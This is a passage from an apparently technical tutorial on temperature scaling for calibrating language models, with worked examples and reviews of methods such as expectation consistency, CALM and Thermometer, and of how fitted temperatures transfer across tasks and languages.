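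Two quick checks would catch most such faults. First, the observed and expected NLL should be nearly equal at the fitted temperature. Second, the NLL on the calibration set should be no higher at the fitted temperature than at T = 1, since the search range includes T = 1.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 20 questions with two options each. On every question, its preferred option has a logit 3 higher than the other. With two options, the softmax reduces to the function

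$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $x$ is the gap between the logits. The model's confidence is therefore σ(3), or 0.953, on every question. It gets 14 of them right, which is an accuracy of 0.70.

The slope of the average loss is 3 × (σ(3β) − 0.70), so the loss is lowest when the confidence, σ(3β), equals the accuracy, 0.70. Bisection finds this point by checking at each step whether confidence is too high or too low. The first row below shows the unscaled model, and the search then runs between β = 0 and β = 1.

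| β | T | Confidence | NLL | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.949 | lower β |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.818 | 0.651 | lower β |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.679 | 0.612 | raise β |
| 0.375 | 2.67 | 0.755 | 0.619 | lower β |
| 0.3125 | 3.2 | 0.719 | 0.612 | lower β |
| 0.28125 | 3.56 | 0.699 | 0.611 | raise β |

This example is simple enough to solve directly. The gap that gives a confidence of 0.70 is log(0.70/0.30), or 0.847, so T = 3/0.847 ≈ 3.54.

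| Measure | T = 1 | T = 3.54 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed NLL | 0.949 | 0.611 |
| Expected NLL | 0.191 | 0.611 |
| Brier score of the chosen answer | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| ECE | 0.253 | 0 |

The model still answers the same 14 questions correctly. The method guarantees an ECE of zero here because every question has the same logit gap and the fit used these same questions. If the model gets 12 of the next 20 right, its ECE on those will be 0.10.

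### When the fit has no usable answer

Now suppose the model gets all 20 questions right. Every increase in β reduces the loss, so the search never reaches a minimum. The temperature falls towards zero, and the model's confidence rises towards 1 on every question. Mattei and Loureiro show that this happens whenever the model makes no errors on the calibration set. If it makes at least one error but does better than chance, there is a single best temperature.

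When the model makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the set is usually just too small to include one. A model that is right 86% of the time still has about a 5% chance of answering 20 out of 20 questions correctly. Absolute confidence would be appropriate if the model never made mistakes on this kind of question, but when it later makes one, a confidence near 1 leads to a very large loss.

One remedy is to require β ≤ 1, so scaling can never make the model more confident. If the set contains no errors, the search stops at β = 1 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. But this limit also prevents scaling from correcting an underconfident model.

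A gentler remedy is to mix the tempered probabilities with a small amount of equal probability. *Rethinking Early Stopping* uses

$$p^{\text{final}}_k = \frac{n}{n+1}\,p_k(\beta) + \frac{1}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1}{K}$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration questions and $K$ the number of options. With 20 questions and two options, confidence can't exceed 20/21 + 1/42, or 0.976. With 2,000 questions the limit is above 0.999, so the correction fades as evidence accumulates. Mixing in equal amounts for all options doesn't change their order, so the model's answers stay the same.

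The search can also push the temperature up without limit. If the model had got only 10 of the 20 questions right, the best confidence would be 0.50, which requires an infinite temperature. With fewer than 10 right, the lowest loss would be at a negative β, which would reverse the model's ranking. Either result can occur on any set of questions where the correct options' logits are, on average, no higher than the logits of all the options. It makes sense to check the data for a mistake, such as an answer key in the wrong order, before drawing conclusions about the model.

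### Matching average confidence to accuracy

In the worked example, minimising the NLL made average confidence equal to accuracy. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, use this equality as the fitting rule. Their method chooses the temperature at which

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_k\, \text{softmax}(z_i/T)_k = \text{accuracy on the calibration set}$$

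The left side is the model's average confidence in its chosen answers. It falls steadily from 1 to 1/K as T rises, so bisection finds the solution as long as accuracy lies between those two values. If the calibration set contains no errors, this method fails as minimizing NLL does, because an average confidence of 1 requires a temperature of zero.

The two methods usually give different temperatures when questions have different logit gaps. Suppose a model has a gap of 1 on ten two-option questions and gets six right, and a gap of 5 on another ten and gets eight right. Minimising the NLL gives T = 3.51, while expectation consistency gives T = 3.25. The NLL gives more weight to questions with large gaps because a change in temperature changes those gaps more.

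| Method | T | Confidence where 60% are right | Confidence where 80% are right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest NLL | 3.51 | 0.571 | 0.806 | 0.018 |
| Expectation consistency | 3.25 | 0.576 | 0.824 | 0.024 |

Expectation consistency makes average confidence equal to the overall accuracy of 70%, but only because underconfidence on the first group cancels overconfidence on the second. In this case, the temperature that minimizes NLL gives a lower ECE.

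Expectation consistency did slightly better than standard temperature scaling in Clarté and colleagues' own tests. Across eight combinations of network and image dataset, its ECE was never higher. The largest difference was half a percentage point, on two networks with unscaled ECEs of 7.9% and 19.9%. Clarté and colleagues also describe an artificial setting in which their method does clearly better. These tests did not involve language models, and the differences on real images are small enough that either method is a reasonable choice. Fitting both takes little compute, and a large gap between the two temperatures is a sign that a single temperature does not describe the model's errors well.

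A third approach is to pick the temperature with the lowest ECE, as Xiao and colleagues did in their comparison with fine-tuning. This optimises the reported measure directly. But ECE can jump when a small change in temperature moves answers from one bin to another, so it may have several low points, and the temperature with the lowest ECE can depend on the choice of bins.

### Checking the result

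Because ECE does not measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, a report should also give the NLL and the Brier score before and after scaling. Berta and colleagues explain that these comparisons are informative because each score is, on average, the sum of calibration error and refinement error. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible recalibration.

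Temperature scaling can change only the calibration error in the expected NLL. Anyone who knows the temperature can undo the scaling, so it destroys no information, and *Rethinking Early Stopping* proves that such a reversible change leaves refinement error unchanged. The same holds for the Brier score if the score counts every option, not just the chosen one. In the worked example, the NLL fell by 0.338, and no other temperature could have reduced the remaining 0.611.

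If ECE improves on the test set while NLL gets worse, something is probably wrong. Overconfidence and underconfidence may be cancelling out within bins, or the new temperature may be so low that it leaves a few wrong answers with too much confidence.

#### Changing the bins

Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out when computing expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose half the answers have a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.90, while the other half have a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85. In a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.875, so the ECE is zero. With a separate bin for each group, the ECE is 0.10.

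Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because they hold fewer answers and chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model has a confidence of 0.70 on each answer in a bin of ten, its accuracy in that bin will differ from 0.70 by an average of 0.11. In a bin of 1,000, the average difference is only about 0.01. ECE counts every gap as positive, so chance gaps add up instead of cancelling, and a small test set makes a well-calibrated model look worse than it is.

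There is no correct number of bins. A practical check is to compute ECE with several numbers of bins, using both equal-width and equal-count bins. If temperature scaling lowers ECE under some choices and raises it under others, the evidence that it helps is weak. Guo and colleagues reported an ECE of 0.85% before scaling and 0.91% after for a network that classified Reuters news articles. They noted that the split of the data or the choice of bins might have affected these measurements.

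A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, which helps to show where the calibration errors are. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Each point needs a count of the answers in its bin, because otherwise a large gap based on three answers looks as serious as one based on 3,000.

#### Breaking the results down by subject

A model can have a good overall score while being overconfident in some subjects and underconfident in others, as in the earlier example of history and chemistry. These errors show up when average confidence is compared with accuracy in each subject separately.

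Calibration gaps are hard to judge in subjects with few questions. With 50 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a 10-point gap could easily be chance. In a test with dozens of subjects, a few will show large gaps even if the model is perfectly calibrated in all of them. A gap that appears again on new questions is much better evidence of miscalibration.

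#### Measuring uncertainty

Both the fitted temperature and the test scores depend on which questions were in the sample. The bootstrap is a simple way to measure how much they vary from sample to sample. It draws a new set of the same size from the original questions, at random and with repeats allowed, and reruns the analysis on it. After a thousand or so rounds, the spread of the results estimates this variation.

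Each round should use the same drawn questions to compute the test scores before and after scaling. This gives an interval for the improvement, which is usually narrower than the separate intervals for the two scores would suggest. The interval includes uncertainty about the temperature only if each round also draws a new calibration set and refits the temperature.

The 20 questions in the example are too few to determine the temperature precisely. A standard 95% interval for an accuracy of 14 out of 20 runs from about 48% to 85%. At the upper end, the right temperature would be 1.7. At the lower end, the model is right less than half the time, and no finite temperature works. About one bootstrap round in twenty would contain ten or fewer correct answers and give no usable temperature. With 2,000 questions and the same accuracy, the interval for the temperature would run from about 3.2 to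 4.0.

### How a temperature can reorder questions

Temperature scaling keeps the order of the options within a question, but it can change which of two questions the model is more confident about. This can happen only with three or more options. With two options, confidence depends only on the gap between their logits, and dividing every gap by the same temperature leaves the questions in the same order.

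The next table shows two questions with four options each.

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, −18, −18 | 0.982 | 0.881 |
| 6, 0, 0, 0 | 0.993 | 0.870 |

On the first question, the model has only one serious alternative to its answer. On the second, it has three, each less likely relative to the leading answer. At T = 1, those three are so unlikely that their number hardly matters. A higher temperature makes all three more likely, and above about T = 1.8 their combined probability exceeds that of the single alternative on the first question. The model is then less confident in its answer to the second question than in its answer to the first.

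This matters when a system uses confidence to decide which questions to answer and which to pass to a person. Suppose it answers only when its confidence is at least 0.875. At T = 2 it would answer the first question and pass the second to a person. The unscaled model was more confident about the second, and changing the threshold can't restore that order.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* reports that temperature scaling can also change the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), a common measure of ranking, when there are more than two classes and each is compared against all the others. For a two-way distinction, AUROC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. A useful version for a language model treats right answers as positive and wrong ones as negative, with confidence as the score. Comparing this AUROC before and after scaling shows whether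 the ranking improved or worsened.

### More flexible corrections

Vector scaling gives each option its own multiplier and offset, so it has eight parameters for four options. Matrix scaling also lets each option's new logit depend on all the old ones, which takes 20. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in machine learning, notes that vector scaling can correct errors that differ between classes, unlike a single temperature. In a multiple-choice test, it could reduce a model's habit of choosing A too often. But the letter A stands for something different in each question, so the extra parameters can't correct overconfidence about a particular subject. They are likely to be more useful when labels have fixed meanings, such as "positive" and "negative" in a set of reviews. They also increase the risk of overfitting. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, compares matrix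 scaling to adding another layer to the network. In Berta and colleagues' tabular tests, ordinary matrix scaling raised the average NLL by 0.064, while their own version, which penalises large departures from a single temperature, lowered it by 0.021. The best implementation of temperature scaling lowered it by 0.015, so matrix scaling did better only with the penalty. Unlike temperature scaling, both methods can also change the model's answers, for better or worse, so Mattei and Loureiro recommend temperature scaling for a model that is already very accurate.

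## How a fitted temperature carries over to new tasks

People often use language models on tasks that have no labelled questions. One option is to fit a pooled temperature on labelled data from other tasks and use it unchanged on the new one. How well this works depends on how much the best temperature varies from task to task.

### Why tasks need different temperatures

For two-option questions that all have the same logit gap, the best temperature has a simple formula:

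$$T = \frac{\text{logit gap}}{\log\bigl(\text{accuracy}/(1-\text{accuracy})\bigr)}$$

The top of the fraction is the log-odds the model gives its own answers, and the bottom is the log-odds that its accuracy justifies. In the earlier example of 20 questions, the gap was 3 and the model got 14 right, so the best temperature was 3.54. Suppose the same model answers another 20 questions, again with a gap of 3 on each, and gets 19 right. The bottom of the fraction is now log(19), or 2.94, so the best temperature is 1.02, which is almost no correction.

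Fitting one temperature to all 40 questions gives 1.93, because the model got 33 of them right and 33/40 is 0.825.

| | First set | Second set | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.825 |
| Best temperature | 3.54 | 1.02 | 1.93 |
| Confidence at T = 1 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Confidence at T = 1.93 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| ECE at T = 1 | 0.253 | 0.003 | 0.128 |
| ECE at T = 1.93 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
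| NLL at T = 1 | 0.949 | 0.199 | 0.574 |
| NLL at T = 1.93 | 0.658 | 0.270 | 0.464 |

At T = 1.93, the ECE of the combined data is zero, but the model is overconfident by 0.125 on the first set and underconfident by the same amount on the second. The average of the two sets' ECEs barely changes, from 0.128 to 0.125, because the pooled temperature halves the error on the first set but introduces an error of the same size on the second. The NLL improves overall but gets worse on the second set.

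A temperature carries over when the logit gaps are proportional to the log-odds of being right, so two sets can differ in difficulty and still share a temperature. If the model's logit gap on the second set had been 10.4 instead of 3, a temperature of 3.54 would have suited both sets. Pure sharpening of a calibrated model would produce this proportionality, which is consistent with the success of T = 2.5 in Kadavath and colleagues' test.

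### New subjects in a familiar format

Shen and colleagues tested pooled temperatures on Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat 7B. They used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. For each subject, they fitted a single temperature on the other 56 and applied it to that subject. They did the same with 23 tasks from BIG-bench, a more varied collection that includes arithmetic, fact checking and spotting logical fallacies.

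Their third benchmark, MRQA, consists of reading-comprehension datasets with written answers. They fitted the temperature on six of the datasets and tested it on six others. The model wrote a short answer, was asked whether that answer was correct, and chose between "A. Yes" and "B. No", so its confidence was again the probability of a letter.

The next table gives the average ECE. The last two columns, calculated from the published averages, show how much of the improvement the pooled temperature achieved, compared with a task-specific temperature.

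| Benchmark | No scaling | Pooled temperature | Task-specific temperature | Share of ECE improvement | Share of NLL improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.062 | 71% | 91% |
| BIG-bench | 0.233 | 0.087 | 0.044 | 77% | 91% |
| MRQA | 0.127 | 0.071 | 0.029 | 57% | 83% |

The pooled temperature looks better on NLL than on ECE because the NLL curve is almost flat near its minimum, so a slightly wrong temperature barely raises NLL. In the set with 14 of 20 correct, using T = 3 instead of 3.54 loses less than 1% of the possible improvement in NLL but leaves an ECE of 0.031, about 12% of the original error. ECE is therefore the more relevant score for someone who needs confidence to match accuracy. An ECE of 0.119 is still a gap of about 12 percentage points between the two on a typical MMLU subject.

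The task-specific figures are a best case because the temperature was fitted using labels from the task being tested. Some of the remaining ECE of 0.062 on MMLU is probably due to chance, which inflates ECE on subjects with few questions.

Results also vary by model. On FLAN-T5-XL, an instruction-tuned model from another family, the pooled temperature achieved 75% of the ECE improvement on MMLU but only 48% on BIG-bench. In all these comparisons, though, average ECE was lower with a pooled temperature than with no temperature scaling.

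### From chat data to multiple choice

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a much less encouraging result in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*. They used the same four preference-tuned models as Xiao and colleagues and fitted each temperature on Alpaca, a dataset of 52,002 instructions with written responses. Chat data like this is appealing because it is plentiful and covers many subjects, and Xie and colleagues also fitted single temperatures on it. Jin and colleagues then applied the temperatures to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, medical entrance exams and two sets of science questions. For comparison, they also fitted temperatures on separate questions from the same mix.

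| Model | T from Alpaca | T from multiple choice | ECE, no scaling | ECE, T from Alpaca | ECE, T from multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.53 | 2.18 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.85 | 1.42 | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.48 | 1.98 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.00 | 6.44 | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The fitted temperatures explain the errors. For Llama and Vicuna, the Alpaca temperature was below 1, so it sharpened models that were already overconfident on multiple choice. For Mistral, it adjusted confidence in the right direction but was far too low. Only OLMo's two temperatures were close, and its Alpaca temperature worked almost as well as the other.

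The temperatures fitted on multiple-choice questions also range from 1.42 to 6.44 across four models of similar size, so a temperature fitted on one model is a poor guess for another, even on the same questions. An updated release or a quantised copy (one that stores its weights at lower precision) may differ less from the original model, but its logits will still have changed, so the temperature needs checking again.

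The two experiments disagree less than they seem to, because they tested different changes. Shen and colleagues changed the subject and kept nearly everything else fixed, including the lettered options and the one-letter answer. Jin and colleagues went from Alpaca to multiple choice, which changes the subject, the format and probably the kind of token. They don't specify which tokens they scored on Alpaca, but its targets are written responses, so most were probably ordinary words in the middle of a sentence. A model's accuracy and logit gaps on such words are a poor guide to its accuracy and logit gaps when it chooses among four letters.

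The fitting data also differed in variety, since each pooled MMLU temperature came from 56 subjects and the Alpaca temperature came from one dataset. These results don't show which change worsened calibration. Fitting temperatures for the same four models on multiple-choice questions from other subjects would separate the effect of changing the subject from the effect of changing the format.

### Retraining instead of rescaling

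Jin and colleagues conclude that the model itself should change, so that its calibration holds across datasets. Their method, Calibration for Large Models via Bilevel Optimization (CALM), replaces the single temperature with a multiplier and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, and adjusts these while fine-tuning the model. Training works at two levels:

- The lower level trains the model's weights to predict the training responses, given the current multipliers and offsets.
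- The upper level changes the multipliers and offsets to raise the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out inputs. It needs no labels, because it assumes that the model is overconfident and that spreading out its probabilities will help.

Maximising entropy alone would make all probabilities equal, so each update must also keep the weights close to the best solution of the lower-level problem. The next table shows results for models trained with CALM on Alpaca and tested on multiple-choice questions.

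| Model | ECE, no scaling | ECE with CALM | ECE over three training runs (mean ± standard deviation) | Accuracy before | Accuracy with CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.105 | 0.110 ± 0.085 | 66.80% | 64.45% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.040 ± 0.002 | 44.70% | 44.95% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.088 | 0.089 ± 0.002 | 59.70% | 58.95% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.082 | 0.149 ± 0.121 | 59.80% | 51.60% |

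CALM beat the Alpaca temperature on three of the four models and improved calibration on all four. But the largest improvement, on Mistral, came with a drop of eight percentage points in accuracy, and the improvement shrank from 0.253 to 0.186 when averaged over three runs that differed only in their random seed. For Llama, the spread between runs is about as large as the improvement. Llama's scores on five other tests of language ability also fell by an average of 5.8 points.

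Jin and colleagues picked the learning rates that gave the lowest ECE while keeping more than 80% of the original accuracy, but they don't make clear which questions they used to pick them. If they used the test questions, CALM benefited from multiple-choice labels that weren't used to fit the Alpaca temperature.

On Mistral, they also tried a version with one multiplier and one offset for the whole vocabulary. Its ECE was 0.314, little better than with no correction, against 0.082 for the full method. They take this as evidence that a single number is too restrictive. That may be so, but a single temperature of 6.44 brought the same model's ECE to 0.056 without changing its accuracy. The single multiplier did poorly because fitting it on Alpaca gave the wrong value.

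In a separate test with written answers, CALM trained on one set of trivia questions and answered 300 from another. Confidence was the share of 20 sampled answers that had the same meaning. ECE averaged 0.067 over the four models, compared with 0.085 for the original models, but the comparison did not include temperature scaling.

When labelled multiple-choice questions were available for training and fitting, temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than CALM on all four models, ranging from 0.022 to 0.059 compared with 0.038 to 0.253 for CALM. CALM raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.5 points in that setting, but it took about two hours on one graphics processor, while fitting a temperature took less than a minute.

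### Errors that cancel across tasks

The example with two sets of 20 questions closely resembles a result on real data. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) studied image classifiers on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as added noise, at five levels of severity. With the clean photographs, this gives 76 groups, or domains. When they fitted one temperature on all the groups together, the ECE was low on the combined data but much higher on most individual groups.

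They propose reporting the average of the domains' own ECEs, which they call multi-domain ECE:

$$\text{multi-domain ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{ECE}(\mathcal{D}_k)$$

Here $K$ is the number of domains and $\mathcal{D}_k$ is the data from domain $k$. For the two sets of 20 questions at T = 1.93, the multi-domain ECE is 0.125, while the ordinary ECE is zero.

Their remedy is to let the temperature depend on the input:

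1. Fit a separate temperature on labelled data from each domain.
2. Run the classifier on the images and store its internal features, taken from the layer just before the output. Label every image with the temperature of its domain.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the temperature from the features.
4. For a new image, compute the features, predict a temperature and divide the logits by it.

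The system requires no domain label for a new image. The table shows the average ECE on domains not used in the fitting, for one architecture (ResNet-50).

| Dataset | No scaling | Pooled temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C) | 6.9% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Microscope images of cells (RxRx1) | 26.2% | 13.8% | 5.3% |
| Landmarks (GLDv2) | 11.4% | 10.8% | 9.8% |

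The predicted temperature had the lowest error in all ten combinations of network and dataset. The pooled temperature helped in nine and slightly hurt in one. Yu and colleagues expect their method to work when a new domain resembles the old ones, such as a mixture of them. A new severity of a familiar corruption fits that description much better than a move from chat to multiple choice. Shen and colleagues develop the same idea in their predictor for language models.

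*Zuse* (Imam, 2026) found that a language model's calibration errors on different sources of questions can partly cancel when the questions are combined. Imam built three decision models, which are language models adapted to choose among given answers by outputting only a probability for each, and tested them on 20,044 questions from 11 sources that had not appeared in training. The largest model had an ECE of 0.016 on the combined questions. Its ECE was 0.035 when measured within each source and averaged by number of questions, and 0.091 on the worst source.

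All three models were overconfident on knowledge questions and underconfident when judging whether sentences were grammatical, so no single temperature can correct both. For the largest model, the temperature Imam fitted on development data reduced the error on 7 of the 11 sources. Fitting a separate temperature for each source would have given values from about 0.25 to 2.5.

A low combined ECE guarantees little about calibration on a new task. In a further test, the largest model had to decide whether to use a tool, answer directly, ask for more information or decline. Its average confidence was 72.9%, but its accuracy was 57.5%. The test used a compressed 4-bit copy of the model, so compression may account for part of the gap.

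Imam's company sells these models, and he trained most versions only once. The models also have a purpose-built output layer and aren't ordinary chat models, so the exact range of temperatures may not apply elsewhere. But a tenfold range within one model suggests that the spread Jin and colleagues found isn't an artifact of using Alpaca.

### New languages

Imam could also separate the effect of language from that of task, because two of his sources contain the same questions in 26 European languages. With 400 questions per language, the gap between average confidence and accuracy varied between languages with a standard deviation of 0.015, compared with about 0.014 expected from chance alone. He concludes that a known task in a new language needs less recalibration than a new task.

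That conclusion doesn't extend to every language. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 decision models on matched questions in 14 languages. On average, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower in the other languages than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. The models were therefore more overconfident than in English, by 3.5 points in Swahili, 2.7 in Tamil and Thai, and less than one point in German, French and Spanish.

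Imam's test was too small to detect an effect smaller than one point. It also used reading and topic questions, and Du and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy on topic questions in any language. The two studies are compatible if the problem occurs mostly in languages where the underlying models are weak and on harder kinds of question.

Du and colleagues also fitted a temperature for each language on 500 labelled questions, which lowered the average ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%. The English temperature was too high for the other languages and left the models underconfident by 2.1 points. This is surprising because models that are more overconfident outside English should need a higher temperature there. Differences in the mix of tasks between languages may be the reason. For two of the 25 models, no single temperature helped.

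No choice of temperature would recover all of the loss. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones (100 is perfect, 50 is chance) fell from 88.9 in English to an average of 86.7 in the other languages. Confidence thresholds set so that accepted answers were 95% accurate in English gave 90.0% accuracy in Tamil, doubling the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

How a test set was translated also matters. Overconfidence grew by 1.9 points relative to English on questions translated by people, but did not grow on questions that Du and colleagues had translated with a language model. The two sets contained different questions, so the researchers also compared human and machine translations of the same questions. The models scored higher on the machine translations in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language. Testing a temperature fitted on English with machine-translated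 questions may therefore wrongly suggest that it carries over.

### Testing on held-out tasks

The usual way to check a fitted temperature is to shuffle the labelled questions from all tasks, fit on one half and test on the other. This gives almost no evidence of how well the temperature works on new tasks, because every task has questions in both halves.

Testing on a mix of the two sets of 20 questions can be misleading. If each half of the split contains an equal share of both sets and the accuracies hold, the fitted temperature is about 1.93 and the test ECE is about zero. The result is much worse when a whole set is held out. A temperature fitted on the first set gives a confidence of 0.70 on the second, where accuracy is 0.95. A temperature fitted on the second gives 0.95 on the first, where accuracy is 0.70. The ECE is 0.25 in both cases, compared with an average of 0.128 without scaling.

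With only two tasks, leaving one out changes the fitted temperature a great deal. With dozens, it changes little, and the test gives a realistic picture of what will happen on the next task. It takes five steps:

1. Sort the labelled questions into tasks. Keep close relatives together, such as two sets drawn from the same exam, or the held-out task won't really be new.
2. For each task, fit a temperature on all the others. Give every task equal weight, since otherwise the largest ones decide the result.
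3. Apply that temperature to the held-out task. Record the ECE, the NLL and the difference between average confidence and accuracy, and compare them with the values at T = 1.
4. Fit a temperature on half of the held-out task and score it on the other half. This estimates what labels from that task would have been worth. On a small task, it is also a fairer target than an ECE of zero.
5. Report the average over tasks, the worst task, and the number of tasks on which the pooled temperature did worse than no scaling.

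The held-out groups should differ from the rest in the way that future use will differ from the calibration data. If users will write their own prompts, the test should hold out whole prompt formats. If the model will serve new languages, the test should hold out languages, preferably with questions that people wrote or translated.

It also helps to list the task-specific temperatures from step 4. If they fall between 2 and 3, a pooled temperature is probably good enough. If some are below 1 and others above, a pooled temperature will shift confidence in the wrong direction on some tasks, and it is worth labelling data from the new task. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) defends such labelling as routine, comparing it to the small datasets that developers already use to adapt a general model to a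 particular field.

Refitting the temperature for a new task may not take many labels. Du and colleagues reset the confidence threshold separately for each language, aiming for 95% accuracy. Accuracy on new questions was 93.7% with 50 labelled questions, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500. These results are for thresholds, but a temperature is also a single number estimated from labelled answers, so a few hundred questions from the new task is a reasonable starting point.

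## Predicting a task's temperature without labels

A new task often comes with many questions but no labelled answers. A pooled temperature doesn't use those questions, although they may indicate how overconfident the model will be. Thermometer, the method of Shen and colleagues, trains a small network on labelled data from other tasks to predict a temperature from the new task's questions alone. A later method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), uses no labels at any stage. It fits the temperature that brings a tuned model's probabilities closest to those of its base model.

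Thermometer followed similar methods in image classification, including Yu and colleagues' regression. In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) predicted a separate temperature for each image. They compressed the classifier's internal features so that the images of each class formed a cluster, then used a small network to predict a temperature from each image's position relative to the clusters. Position was useful because misclassified images tended to lie far from the cluster centres.

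Joy and colleagues also explain why a classifier can't learn the temperature during its own training. By the end of training, the classifier gets almost every example right, so the temperature would keep falling, as it does when the classifier makes no errors on a calibration set. A temperature predictor therefore has to learn from labelled examples outside the classifier's training data, including some that the classifier gets wrong.

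### How Thermometer works

A language model computes its logits from the vector that its last layer outputs. In LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, this vector has 4,096 entries. Thermometer takes the vector from just before the model answers as input and outputs one positive number. Thermometer has about 6.3 million weights, less than a thousandth of the language model's size.

To get a temperature for a new task:

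1. Collect unlabelled questions from the task and write them as prompts, in the format the model will receive.
2. Run the language model on each prompt and keep the last-layer vector.
3. Pass each vector through the predictor and average the outputs. The average is the task's temperature.
4. Divide the logits by this temperature on every question from the task.

Training uses labelled questions from many other tasks, and the language model's own weights stay fixed:

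1. Pick a training task at random and draw a batch of 128 questions from it.
2. Predict a number for each question and average them to get a temperature $\bar t$.
3. Compute the loss on the correct answers at that temperature, and add a small penalty for implausible temperatures.
4. Change the predictor's weights slightly to reduce the total, then repeat with another task.

For a batch of $N$ questions with prompts $x_n$ and correct answers $y_n$, the total is

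$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n, \bar t\,) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{B} \log p_{\text{prior}}(\bar t\,)$$

where $B$ is the number of batches in the training data and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The prior is a Gamma distribution with shape 1.25 and scale 4. Its logarithm is $0.25 \log \bar t - \bar t/4$ plus a constant, which is highest at $\bar t = 1$, falls slowly above 1 and drops without limit as the temperature approaches zero. It expresses a weak belief that the model needs no correction.

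The penalty is tiny at the chosen strength of λ = 0.01, but training became unstable when Shen and colleagues removed it. At λ = 1 it held temperatures too close to 1, and the ECE on MMLU rose from 0.078 to 0.101. The paper's displayed objective has the opposite sign on the prior term, which would reward temperatures far from 1 if implemented as written, but its training algorithm has the sign used here.

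The predictor has to learn different temperatures for the two invented sets of 20 questions from the previous section. The model had a logit gap of 3 on every question, but got 14 right in the first set and 19 in the second. Suppose the predictor starts by giving both sets a temperature of 2, for a confidence of 0.818. That confidence is too high for the first set, so training on it raises the predicted temperature, but too low for the second, so training on that set lowers it. The logits are the same in both sets, so the predictor can't use them to distinguish the sets. It can succeed only if something else in the last-layer vectors differs, such as traces of the subject or the style of question.

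This also limits the predictor on a new task. Without labels showing whether the model's answers are right, it can only base the temperature on how closely the questions resemble others on which the model was overconfident.

### Why the temperature is an average

Averaging the outputs may look like a convenience, but it follows from a probabilistic model. Shen and colleagues treat each task's temperature τ as an unknown quantity. Ideally, training would maximise the probability of all the correct answers, averaged over the possible values of τ. That is hard to compute, so they maximise a lower bound on its logarithm, which for one task is

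$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(\text{answers} \mid \tau)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\tau)\,\|\,p_{\text{prior}}(\tau)\bigr)$$

Here $q$ is an estimate of where the task's temperature lies. They build it by multiplying together one Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve per question, each centred on the predictor's output $t_n$ for that question and all with the same small variance ε:

$$q(\tau) \propto \prod_{n=1}^{N} \exp\left(-\frac{(\tau - t_n)^2}{2\varepsilon}\right)$$

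Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and the sum of squares splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} (\tau - t_n)^2 = N(\tau - \bar t\,)^2 + \sum_{n=1}^{N} (t_n - \bar t\,)^2$$

The second part does not depend on τ, so it only affects the constant in front. The rest is a single Gaussian with mean $\bar t$ and variance ε/N. The mean is an unweighted average because every question's curve has the same width. If the predictor also gave each question its own variance, questions with narrower curves would get more weight.

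Shen and colleagues set ε to 0.01. MMLU's professional law subject has 1,533 questions, which gives $q$ a standard deviation of about 0.0026, so replacing $q$ with its centre, $\bar t$, loses almost nothing. The first term of the bound becomes the log-probability of the answers at $\bar t$. The KL term contributes the log-prior at $\bar t$ and a quantity that is constant because the width of $q$ does not depend on the predictor's weights. Reversing the signs gives the training loss, apart from λ, which Shen and colleagues added to control the balance between the two terms.

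The standard deviation of 0.0026 is not a reliable measure of uncertainty about the temperature, because it comes from a variance chosen by hand and a formula that treats every prompt as independent evidence. If the predictor is wrong about a whole subject, more prompts from that subject will shrink the standard deviation around the wrong temperature.

### Results on held-out tasks

Shen and colleagues tested Thermometer on the same benchmarks they used for pooled temperatures. For each task in MMLU and BIG-bench, they trained a new predictor on all the other tasks in that benchmark. For MRQA, they kept the same split of six training and six test datasets. The last column, calculated from the published averages, shows how much of the gap between a pooled temperature and a task-specific one the predictor closed.

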